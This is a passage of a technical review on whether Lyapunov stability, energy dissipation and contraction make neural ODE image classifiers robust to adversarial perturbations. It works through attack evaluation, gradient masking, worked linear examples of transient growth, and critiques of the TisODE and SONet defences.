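# Do energy dissipation and Lyapunov stability make continuous-time neural networks robust to adversarial inputs?

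## Adversarial inputs, neural ODEs and the kinds of stability

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network whose hidden state evolves according to a learned differential equation instead of passing through a fixed stack of layers. Like other neural networks, neural ODEs that classify images are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network assign the wrong class. Since 2019 researchers have tried to prevent this by constraining the differential equation. Most have made the state lose energy, settle at stable points or move closer to neighbouring states, expecting the effect of a small malicious change to die out as the state evolves. Others have made the system conserve energy.

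Vulnerability to adversarial inputs was known before neural ODEs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups with discovering it independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by perturbing their inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found the same vulnerability in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

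### The threat model

A classifier F computes one score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For an image x with true label y, an attack succeeds, in the formulation of Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, if it finds a perturbation δ such that

arg max_k F_k(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ still a valid image.

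The attacker can change the input by at most ε, measured in the norm ‖·‖_p. The two most common choices are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

A common setting is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A photograph of a cat in this collection has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Software rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each original value by at most eight levels. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person would still plainly see a cat. If some combination of these shifts makes the classifier give "dog" the highest score, that combination is an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known real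 demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an imperceptible change to a picture moved the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence, and can use them to design an adaptive attack. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output scores, or sometimes only the label.

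### Attacks, and why a failed attack proves little

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss, the error measure that training drives down, with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes this gradient cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes a single step of full size:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the result back inside the permitted set after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They also trained networks on inputs that PGD had perturbed, which is the standard form of adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they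 tried.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and usual loss function, and built AutoAttack to avoid both. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than those papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

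Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack submit many trial inputs and keep the changes that bring the model closer to an error. RayS, also gradient-free, needs only the predicted label. A transfer attack computes its perturbation on one model and applies it to another. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy under transfer and 46% in the white-box setting. When a transfer attack does better than a direct one, the direct attack is flawed.

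The usual problem is gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the network's gradients are a poor guide for finding them. The scale of the scores alone can cause this. Cross-entropy, the loss that most attacks use, has an input gradient close to zero whenever the network assigns almost all probability to one class, and multiplying every score by a large constant produces that condition without changing any decision. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel value, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

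In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine white-box defences without formal proofs from one leading conference and found that seven relied on designs that made their gradients useless to attackers. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The paper sorts the causes into gradients that are missing or numerically wrong, that vary at random, or that vanish or explode over a long computation. The last cause matters most for neural ODEs, because a differential-equation solver feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times. Croce and colleagues count neural ODE layers among the iterative components that make a defence hard to evaluate, and they note that AutoAttack's designers did not have such defences in mind.

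Warning signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack beating a many-step one, random search finding adversarial inputs where gradients find none, and some inputs remaining correctly classified even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence against masking than many authors have assumed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual five signs do not cover every case, so they cannot settle whether a model masks its gradients.

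The difficulty is partly one of logic. An attacker needs one perturbation that works, while a defender has to exclude all of them. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out every perturbation within the budget, bounds the true figure from below. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with controlled sensitivity, uses the two together as a bracket:

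certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on a network's robustness leaves its actual robustness uncertain. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it.

### Networks as flows

Many image classifiers are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input:

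z_{k+1} = z_k + f(z_k, θ_k).

Here z_k is the hidden state after k layers and θ_k holds the learned weights of the next layer. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, asked what happens as the layers multiply and each correction shrinks. In the limit the state moves continuously, along

dz/dt = f(z, t), from time 0 to time T.

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, links neural ODEs to residual networks. It approximates the solution curve with short straight steps, z(t + Δt) ≈ z(t) + Δt · f(z(t), t), and a step size of 1 gives a residual layer. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) states that if the weights stay constant over each unit of time, Euler's method with step size 1 turns a neural ODE into a residual network with one layer per unit of time.

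A proof about the continuous equation applies to the network that actually runs only if the solver follows the equation closely. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the gap between a residual network's hidden states and the matching continuous flow, and that bound does not shrink with depth unless the layers change smoothly from one to the next. Large solver steps can even turn decay into growth. Under dz/dt = −3z, every state shrinks to about 5% of its size in one unit of time, but a single Euler step of size 1 multiplies it by 1 − 3 = −2, doubling its size.

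Chen and colleagues used solvers that choose their own steps to meet a set error tolerance. In their test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with an ODE in place of six residual blocks had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network, with roughly a third as many parameters. The ODE did not receive the image directly, since ordinary layers first reduced its size twice. Later designs mostly keep this arrangement:

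image x → feature extractor g → state z(0) = g(x) → ODE block → state z(T) → linear classifier → scores F(x).

The feature extractor is typically a conventional convolutional network. The linear classifier multiplies the final state by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

In this pipeline, the attacker perturbs x, whereas most stability theorems concern perturbations of z(0). This mismatch affects nearly every method in the field, because the feature extractor g, which maps x to z(0), may enlarge the change. If g can stretch distances by a factor of 20, an image perturbation of length 0.5 can move the starting state by as much as 10, and a theorem about states within distance 1 of some stable point then does not apply. The linear classifier can also magnify any difference that remains after the flow.

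### Stability, energy and contraction

A pendulum is enough to tell the relevant kinds of stability apart. Let q be its angle from the hanging position and p its angular velocity, in units that make the constants equal to 1, and let c ≥ 0 be the strength of friction:

dq/dt = p,  dp/dt = −sin q − c·p.

An equilibrium is a state at which the flow stops. The pendulum has one at rest hanging down and another balanced upright. Its energy is H = p²/2 + 1 − cos q, which is zero at the hanging rest, and differentiating along a trajectory gives

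dH/dt = p·(−sin q − c·p) + sin q · p = −c·p².

The pendulum with friction loses energy whenever it moves, so its flow is dissipative. Without friction its energy stays constant, so the flow is conservative. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, write conservative flows in the general Hamiltonian form dz/dt = J∇H(z), where J is a skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −J). For the frictionless pendulum, J∇H is (p, −sin q), the right-hand side above.

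An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close for ever. More exactly, for every distance r > 0 there is a distance s > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within s of the equilibrium stays within r of it. Asymptotic stability adds that nearby trajectories also converge to the equilibrium as time goes to infinity. A damped pendulum hanging at rest is asymptotically stable, because after a tap its swings die down and it settles back to rest. An undamped pendulum keeps swinging for ever at the same small amplitude, so its hanging equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Its energy stays constant as it swings, which shows that Lyapunov stability does not require dissipation.

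The energy H also serves as a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive at nearby states. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if such a function never increases along trajectories, and an H that stays constant along them meets that condition. For the state to converge to the equilibrium, the function must keep decreasing until the state reaches it.

The set of starting states that end up at a given equilibrium is its region of attraction. For the damped pendulum, this includes every starting state between the two upright positions with energy below 2, the amount needed to reach the top. Asymptotic stability guarantees only that the region contains some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be tiny. A useful defence therefore requires showing that the perturbed states of real images fall inside the region.

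Contraction is a different condition, which requires any two trajectories to approach each other at a stated rate and in a stated norm. Dissipation does not ensure this. For example, two lightly damped pendulums (c = 0.1) might start at rest almost upright, one a thousandth of a radian to the left of the top and the other the same distance to the right. Both lose energy from the moment they move and eventually hang still, but the gap between them grows about sixtyfold over the first five units of time. Conservation does not ensure contraction either, because it keeps one quantity constant along each trajectory while the distance between two trajectories can still change.

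The example matters because a neural ODE stops at a finite time T. The classifier reads off the state at that moment, and convergence at infinity is no help if the perturbation is still large. Kuehn and Wöhrer therefore measure growth over the interval that the network actually uses. Their finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/T) · ln ‖∂z(T)/∂z(0)‖₂,

the average exponential rate at which the flow stretches the worst small displacement of the starting state. An exponent of 0.5 over ten units of time means growth by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. In small networks trained to separate two interleaved half-moons of points in the plane, the exponents were largest along a ridge that traced the boundary between the classes. That is what one would expect: to separate nearby points of different classes, the flow has to push them apart somewhere. The experiments are two-dimensional, and they show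 the pattern without measuring how strong it is on images.

### Margin over sensitivity

Since some stretching is part of the job, a classifier's robustness at a given input has to depend on how much room the correct class has as well as on how fast the scores can change. The margin m measures the room: it is the score of the correct class minus the next best score. The Lipschitz constant L bounds the change, being the largest factor by which the whole network, from image to scores, can enlarge the distance between two inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine the two. If distances are Euclidean, no perturbation smaller than

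m / (√2 · L)

can change the label. The proof is short. If the input moves by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most L·d. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·L·d, the worst case being one in which the leading score falls and its rival rises by equal amounts. The label survives as long as this is less than m.

If an image scores 4.1 for "cat" and 2.0 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin m is 2.1. With L = 2, the radius is 2.1/(1.414 × 2) ≈ 0.74, which covers the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues use in some of their tests. With L = 6, the radius drops to 0.25, which is too small to cover that budget. The ℓ∞ budget from the earlier example is harder to cover. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image shift by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so a guarantee from this formula would require a margin of about 2.5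 times L.

An input may be robust even if its certified radius falls short of the one required, because the known bound on L may be far too high. This bound is usually the product of the constants of the successive parts, here the feature extractor, the ODE block and the linear classifier. For a network trained without regard to sensitivity, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that such a bound was about 40 times larger than an estimate from the steepest gradients they could find. A certificate computed from such a bound is valid but nearly useless. The radius also doesn't show that the label is right. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that confidently misclassifies an input also misclassifies everything in the certified neighbourhood, which is why certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

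The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. If every score in the example is multiplied by ten, the margin rises to 21 and L rises to 20, so the radius is still 0.74. The same cancellation limits what a stable flow can achieve. If an ODE block shrinks all states by a common factor and the linear classifier has no constant term, the differences that an attacker introduces and the differences between cats and dogs both shrink by that factor, and the radius stays the same. To enlarge the radius, the flow has to reduce sensitivity by a larger factor than it reduces the margin, and a proof that its equilibria are stable does not by itself establish this.

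## Two stable linear systems that mishandle small perturbations

Zhao and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a stable flow reduces the margin far more than the sensitivity. The state follows

dx₁/dt = −x₁,  dx₂/dt = −5x₂,

or dx/dt = diag(−1, −5)x in matrix form. The example has no feature extractor, so the attacker perturbs the starting state directly. Each coordinate decays on its own:

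x₁(t) = e^(−t) · x₁(0),  x₂(t) = e^(−5t) · x₂(0).

Every trajectory converges to the origin, so the origin is asymptotically stable and its region of attraction is the whole plane. The distance between any two trajectories also shrinks at every moment, so the flow is a contraction.

### Uneven decay

Suppose that the input (0, 1) belongs to class 1, and that the classifier outputs class 1 if x₂ > x₁ at T = 1 and class 2 otherwise.

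| Starting state | State at T = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.0067) | class 1 |
| (0.1, 1) | (0.037, 0.0067) | class 2 |

The distance between the two states shrinks from 0.1 to 0.037, yet the label changes. The coordinate that identifies class 1 has decayed much faster than the one the attacker perturbed. If the attacker adds δ to x₁, the label flips once δ · e^(−T) reaches e^(−5T), so the smallest perturbation of x₁ that works is

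δ = e^(−4T) ≈ 0.018 at T = 1.

The same rule applied directly to the input would tolerate any δ below 1. The flow divides the effect of the perturbation by e ≈ 2.7 but divides the margin by e⁵ ≈ 148, so the tolerance falls by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55.

An unstable flow can be more robust with the same rule. Under dx/dt = diag(1, 5)x every perturbation grows, but x₂ now grows faster than x₁. The nearest input to (0, 1) that the rule assigns to class 2 is almost one unit away.

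### What a trained classifier can undo

Zhao and colleagues go too far when they state that, for a large enough t, a slightly perturbed class 1 input ends up misclassified "for any linear classifier". Under the rule "class 1 if x₂ > 0", the flow never changes the sign of x₂, so the attacker has to lower x₂ by a full unit to change the label of (0, 1), however long the flow runs. The claim holds for every other fixed line through the origin. A fixed line that misses the origin also fails, because all states end up on the origin's side of it and every input gets the same label.

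The classifier in a neural ODE is usually not fixed in advance, however. Training fits it to the final states, and it can take the distortion into account. Since x₁(0) = e^T · x₁(T) and x₂(0) = e^(5T) · x₂(T), the rule "x₂ > x₁ at the start" is the same as

x₂(T) > e^(−4T) · x₁(T),

which is also a linear rule. At T = 1 the threshold is 0.018 · x₁(T). The perturbed input from the table ends at (0.037, 0.0067), and 0.0067 is ten times the threshold of 0.00067, so this classifier labels it correctly.

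The same substitution works for any linear flow, because the matrix that maps the starting state to the final state is always invertible. A freely trained linear classifier after the flow can therefore draw the same boundaries between inputs as one without the flow, so the flow's stability does not affect how robust the classifier can be. The example does not show that stability harms robustness, only that stability does not determine it.

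Kuehn and Wöhrer saw similar compensation in a small nonlinear network. When they penalised stretching over the whole time interval during training, the trajectories became shorter, but the boundary between the classes hardly moved because the final linear layer had adjusted. A nonlinear flow is also invertible, but a linear classifier cannot always undo it.

The compensation gets harder as T grows. The classifier has to weight x₂ more heavily than x₁ by a factor of e^(4T), which is 55 at T = 1, about 163,000 at T = 3 and more than 10¹⁷ at T = 10. Training may not reach such weights, because the gradient for the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂(T), which is tiny, and any penalty on large weights shrinks them.

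Numerical error sets a harder limit. A solver error of 10⁻⁵ in each coordinate exceeds x₂ from about T = 2.3 onwards if x₂ started at 1. Rounding can have the same effect, because single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and the features of a real network usually mix several directions of the state. A feature that stores x₁ + x₂ loses all trace of x₂ shortly after T = 4 if both started at 1. Beyond that point the stable flow has destroyed the information that the classifier needs, and Zhao and colleagues' conclusion is right in practice.

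### Growth before decay

In the first example every perturbation at least shrinks. Negative eigenvalues do not guarantee even that. Take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂,  dx₂/dt = −2x₂,

whose matrix is [[−1, 10], [0, −2]]. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the origin is again asymptotically stable and attracts the whole plane. Because the system is linear, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equations as the state. A perturbation that starts as (0, 0.1) becomes

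(e^(−t) − e^(−2t), 0.1 · e^(−2t)).

At t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the perturbation is (0.25, 0.025), about 2.5 times its original length. It shrinks back to its original length at about t = 2.2 and keeps shrinking after that.

This growth can change a label. Suppose the classifier outputs class 1 if x₁ > 0 at T = ln 2. The input (0.4, 0) ends at (0.2, 0), so it is assigned to class 1. Without the flow, an attacker would have to move this input by 0.4 to change its label. With the flow, a change in x₂ produces a change 2.5 times as large in x₁, so lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.08 is enough. As before, a retrained linear classifier could compensate.

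The eigenvectors explain the growth. They are (1, 0) for the eigenvalue −1 and (10, −1) for −2, and the angle between them is less than six degrees. Written in terms of these two directions, the perturbation is

(0, 0.1) = (1, 0) + (−1, 0.1),

a sum of two vectors about ten times its own length that almost cancel. Each of them shrinks steadily, but the one on the right shrinks faster, so the cancellation fails and part of the other is exposed. By t = ln 2 they have become (0.5, 0) and (−0.25, 0.025).

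This cannot happen when the matrix is normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023), on computational methods for fluid flow, describes transient growth as interference between nearly parallel eigenvectors. In strongly non-normal systems, it can amplify a perturbation by several orders of magnitude before the decay takes over. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023) notes that if all eigenvalues have negative real parts, every disturbance eventually decays, though not necessarily steadily.

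The same problem can also occur in neural networks. The Jacobian of a flow, the matrix of derivatives of f, governs how small perturbations evolve near a given state. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) describes non-normal Jacobians as typical of neural networks. However, the paper is about networks that imitate physical simulations, so it is not evidence of how much perturbations grow in ODE image classifiers.

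### A bound that holds at finite times

The logarithmic norm, unlike the eigenvalues, does limit growth at every moment. For Euclidean distances it is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the matrix, (A + Aᵀ)/2. Differentiating the squared length of a perturbation v shows why:

d/dt ‖v‖² = 2 · vᵀAv = 2 · vᵀ((A + Aᵀ)/2)v ≤ 2μ‖v‖²,

where μ is the logarithmic norm. It follows that ‖v(t)‖ ≤ e^(μt) · ‖v(0)‖ for all t.

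The symmetric part of the second matrix is [[−1, 5], [5, −2]], with eigenvalues of about 3.5 and −6.5, so μ ≈ 3.5. *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models* (2018) gives the general result that μ, there called the numerical abscissa, equals the fastest initial growth rate of any perturbation. Here, a perturbation along (0.74, 0.67) initially grows at that rate. The one along (0, 0.1) shrinks briefly before it grows.

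The bound becomes loose over time because it uses a growth rate that holds only at the start. At t = ln 2, it allows growth by a factor of 11.5, while the worst perturbation has grown by a factor of about 2.6. The bound is still valid, but the eigenvalues alone would wrongly suggest a factor of at most one half.

The Jacobian of a nonlinear flow changes from state to state, so μ has to be its largest logarithmic norm over the states the flow can reach. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, control this quantity during training, and contractive designs make it negative. A negative μ rules out transient growth and bounds how far a perturbation can move the final state, but the margin at that state may be smaller than the movement. The label can then still flip, as it does in the first example, where μ is −1.

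The arguments for two defences discussed in later sections rely on eigenvalues. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, give a stability proof for SONet that infers from eigenvalues with negative real parts that a norm never increases. The second example shows that this inference is invalid in general. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a small perturbation near a stable equilibrium will hardly affect the final state because the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

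Kang and colleagues train with a stricter condition than the one in their argument. Each diagonal entry of the Jacobian must be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The second matrix fails this test because it has an off-diagonal entry of size 10 in a row whose diagonal entry has size 1. If the condition held at every state, no perturbation could grow in the ℓ∞ norm, but the training objective encourages it only on average over the data.

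### From a stable equilibrium to a robust label

Kang and colleagues' conclusion applies "for large enough T", but a trained network stops at one particular T. In the second example, T = 0.69 is close to the worst choice, and any T below about 2.2 leaves some perturbations larger than they began. The label also depends on where a trajectory is at time T rather than where it eventually goes. Kuehn and Wöhrer point out that one input can lie on the trajectory of another. Both then eventually go to the same place, but they are at different places at time T and may receive different labels.

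The eigenvalues at an equilibrium also don't determine the size of its region of attraction, which has to contain the perturbed states. Both dz/dt = −z and dz/dt = −z + 100z² have an equilibrium at 0 with eigenvalue −1, but in the second system any state that starts above 0.01 moves away from 0. Kang and colleagues rely on a theorem that guarantees a nonlinear flow behaves like its linear approximation in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't give the size of that neighbourhood.

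Transient growth can make a stable equilibrium's region of attraction narrow in particular directions. Asllani and Carletti (2017), in *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems*, modelled a species living in several patches of habitat. When the migration network was normal, the species died out if its density was below a threshold in every patch. On a strongly non-normal network, migration first concentrated the animals in a few patches, and the species survived if this raised the density there above the threshold. Extinction was a stable equilibrium in both cases, but populations could escape it from lower densities on the non-normal network. In a classifier, the same mechanism could carry a slightly perturbed state towards the equilibrium of another class.

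Different classes also need different equilibria. Zhao and colleagues observe that if all states converge to a single asymptotically stable equilibrium, so do the classes. With one equilibrium per class, differences within a region of attraction can die out while differences between regions remain. This requires a nonlinear flow, because a linear one cannot have two isolated equilibria. The equilibria must also be far enough apart because, as Kang and colleagues note, placing them close together shrinks the stable neighbourhood around each. Zhao and colleagues address the single-equilibrium problem differently, using a graph network that conserves energy.

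The feature extractor in front of the flow can also enlarge a perturbation, and Kang and colleagues set no limit on how much. They assume only that the extractor is continuous and maps different images to different states. A defence against perturbed images therefore needs a numerical bound on how far the extractor can move the flow's starting state, and a region of attraction large enough to contain that movement.

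## TisODE and SONet: early stable networks and the effect of the numerical solver

In 2019 two groups reported that neural ODEs resist attacks better than conventional networks, even without any special constraint. *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2019) described them as "natively more robust" than residual networks. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion by comparing them with convolutional networks. It attributed the advantage to a general property of differential equations and introduced TisODE, a network designed to strengthen it. A year later Huang and colleagues designed SONet, which appeared to beat an adversarially trained network, but they then found that most of its robustness came from the numerical solver misleading the attack.

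### The claim of intrinsic robustness

Yan and colleagues built pairs of networks with the same feature extractor, the same final classifier and nearly the same number of parameters. Between the extractor and the classifier, one network had a residual block and the other had an ODE block, which they solved with ten Euler steps of size 0.1. They trained both on clean images and on images with random noise, then attacked them with PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. The test images came from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImgNet10 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The percentages below count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

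| Images and attack size | Convolutional network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, ε = 3/255 | 32.4% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| SVHN, ε = 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImgNet10, ε = 3/255 | 28.6% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| ImgNet10, ε = 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The neural ODE has a large advantage on both digit datasets. On ImgNet10 the advantage is about one percentage point, which is no more than the variation between training runs.

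Yan and colleagues based their explanation on a standard theorem. If f is continuous in time and has a finite Lipschitz constant in z, two trajectories that start at different states never occupy the same state at the same time. When the state is a single number, a trajectory that starts between two others therefore stays between them. A perturbation smaller than the initial distance to either neighbour can then move the final state by no more than the final distance between the neighbours. Yan and colleagues argued that convolutional networks have no such bound.

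The bound is useful only if the neighbours stay close, and the theorem does not guarantee this. Under dz/dt = 5z, trajectories that start at 0.99, 1 and 1.01 keep their order, but the gap between the outer two grows from 0.02 to about 3 in one unit of time. In two or more dimensions, trajectories may not even keep their order, because one can go round its neighbours without meeting them. A one-dimensional residual layer z + f(z) also preserves order whenever the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1, so the property is not specific to differential equations.

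In any number of dimensions, the bound that does hold is Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite:

‖z̃(T) − z(T)‖ ≤ e^(KT) · ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖,

where z̃ is the perturbed trajectory and K is the Lipschitz constant of f. This limits how fast a perturbation can grow but does not make it shrink. Hsieh, Xiao and Liu (2020), in *How Does Noise Help Robustness?*, took the opposite view of unconstrained neural ODEs. They described them as often unstable, with small input perturbations growing along the flow, and proposed injecting random noise into the dynamics.

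### TisODE's steady-state penalty

Yan and colleagues considered K too hard to bound directly, so TisODE (time-invariant steady neural ODE) controls the final state in another way. First, they removed time from f, so that the velocity depends only on the state. If a perturbed trajectory z̃ starts at a point that the clean trajectory z reaches at some later time T′, it then follows the same path, ahead by T′. The two final states differ by

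z̃(T) − z(T) = z(T + T′) − z(T) = ∫ f(z(t)) dt, taken from T to T + T′.

This difference is small if the clean trajectory has almost stopped by time T. The second change is therefore a penalty on any movement after T, added to the training loss with a weight of 0.1:

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖∫ |f(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, taken from T to 2T,

where the sum runs over the training images.

The argument covers only perturbed states that lie on the clean image's trajectory. That trajectory is a single curve in a high-dimensional space, and an attacker can push the state off it in any direction. The penalty does not constrain how the state evolves from there.

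Kang and colleagues illustrated the objection with an ODE in which f is zero everywhere. Its trajectories never meet, f does not depend on time and the steady-state penalty is zero. But the final state equals the starting state, so the block passes on every perturbation at full size. Training might not produce this block, since the network must also classify images, but the example shows that the constraints do not imply robustness.

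TisODE's measured gains over the plain neural ODE are correspondingly small, between 0.2 and 2.7 points in the table. Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison without noisy training images and with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, about three times the usual budget, TisODE kept 7.4% accuracy under PGD and the plain ODE kept 7.8%. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, TisODE kept 45.9% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, compared with 31.4% for the plain ODE, but both networks fell below 1% under PGD.

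Yan and colleagues reported larger gains from combining TisODE with other defences. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a convolutional network that randomly resized and padded its input kept 55.5% accuracy under PGD, and the TisODE version kept 66.0%. Random resizing makes the gradients vary at random, which Athalye and colleagues identified as one cause of gradient masking, so PGD alone is not enough to determine how much of either figure reflects real robustness.

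### SONet's skew-symmetric blocks

SONet (stabilized neural ODE network) builds stability into the equations instead of encouraging it with a penalty. Each block has two state vectors, x and z, which drive each other:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),  dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, σ is a strictly increasing activation function that acts on each component separately, and γ is a damping constant. The block's input sets x(0), and its output is z at the final time. Stacking the two vectors into one state s = (x, z) gives

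ds/dt = σ((A − γI)s), with A = [[0, −Wᵀ], [W, 0]].

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, so sᵀAs = 0 for every state s. Without σ and γ, the block is linear and d/dt ‖s‖² = 2sᵀAs, so the length of the state stays constant. The difference between two states obeys the same equation, so the linear block neither enlarges nor shrinks a perturbation of its full state.

This argument fails once the activation function is included, so Huang and colleagues used eigenvalues instead. The Jacobian of the nonlinear block is D(A − γI), where D is the diagonal matrix of σ's slopes, which are all positive. This Jacobian has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)(A − γI)D^(1/2), and for positive γ these have negative real parts. They conclude from this that ‖s(t)‖ ≤ ‖s(0)‖ at all times.

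Negative eigenvalues do not justify that step, as the second linear example in the previous section showed, and here the conclusion itself can fail. Let x and z be single numbers, with W = 10, σ = tanh and γ = 0, and start at x = z = 1:

dx/dt = −tanh(10z),  dz/dt = tanh(10x).

At first x falls and z rises, both at a rate of almost exactly 1. By t = 1, x has reached 0 and z has reached 1.93, so the length of the state has grown from 1.41 to 1.93. A tiny positive γ barely changes these numbers.

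The state remains bounded in a weaker sense. With σ = tanh, the sum of log cosh yᵢ over the components of y = (A − γI)s changes at the rate −γ‖tanh(y)‖², so it never increases. For positive γ, this keeps s within some finite distance of the origin, though that distance can exceed its initial length. With γ = 0, the block conserves this sum, as the undamped pendulum conserves its energy.

Even a correct bound on length would not limit the distance between two trajectories, which is what the paper's theorem is about. For example, states that move along a circle of radius 1, with their angle θ following dθ/dt = sin θ, never change length. Two states that start at angles of 0.01 and −0.01 radians are initially 0.02 apart, but by t = 5 they are 1.91 apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle. This system is not a SONet block, but it satisfies the bound that the proof claims.

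### A result better than adversarial training

Huang and colleagues tested two designs on CIFAR-10, both based on a ten-layer residual network. SONet uses skew-symmetric blocks throughout, while SOBlock replaces only the first convolutional layer with one. They set the damping γ to 0, although the theorem assumes it is positive, and solved the equations with Dopri5, a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method with adaptive step sizes. They trained both designs on clean images only. For comparison, they trained the same residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. The table gives results for the wider networks, which have 64 channels, with TRADES at its more robust setting. All attacks use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

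| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

Under the usual 20-step PGD attack, SOBlock had 62.35% accuracy, compared with 45.24% for TRADES. It was also 15 points more accurate on clean images, although adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. One ODE block in the first layer did better than a network made entirely of ODE blocks, which is odd because the stability argument applies to every block.

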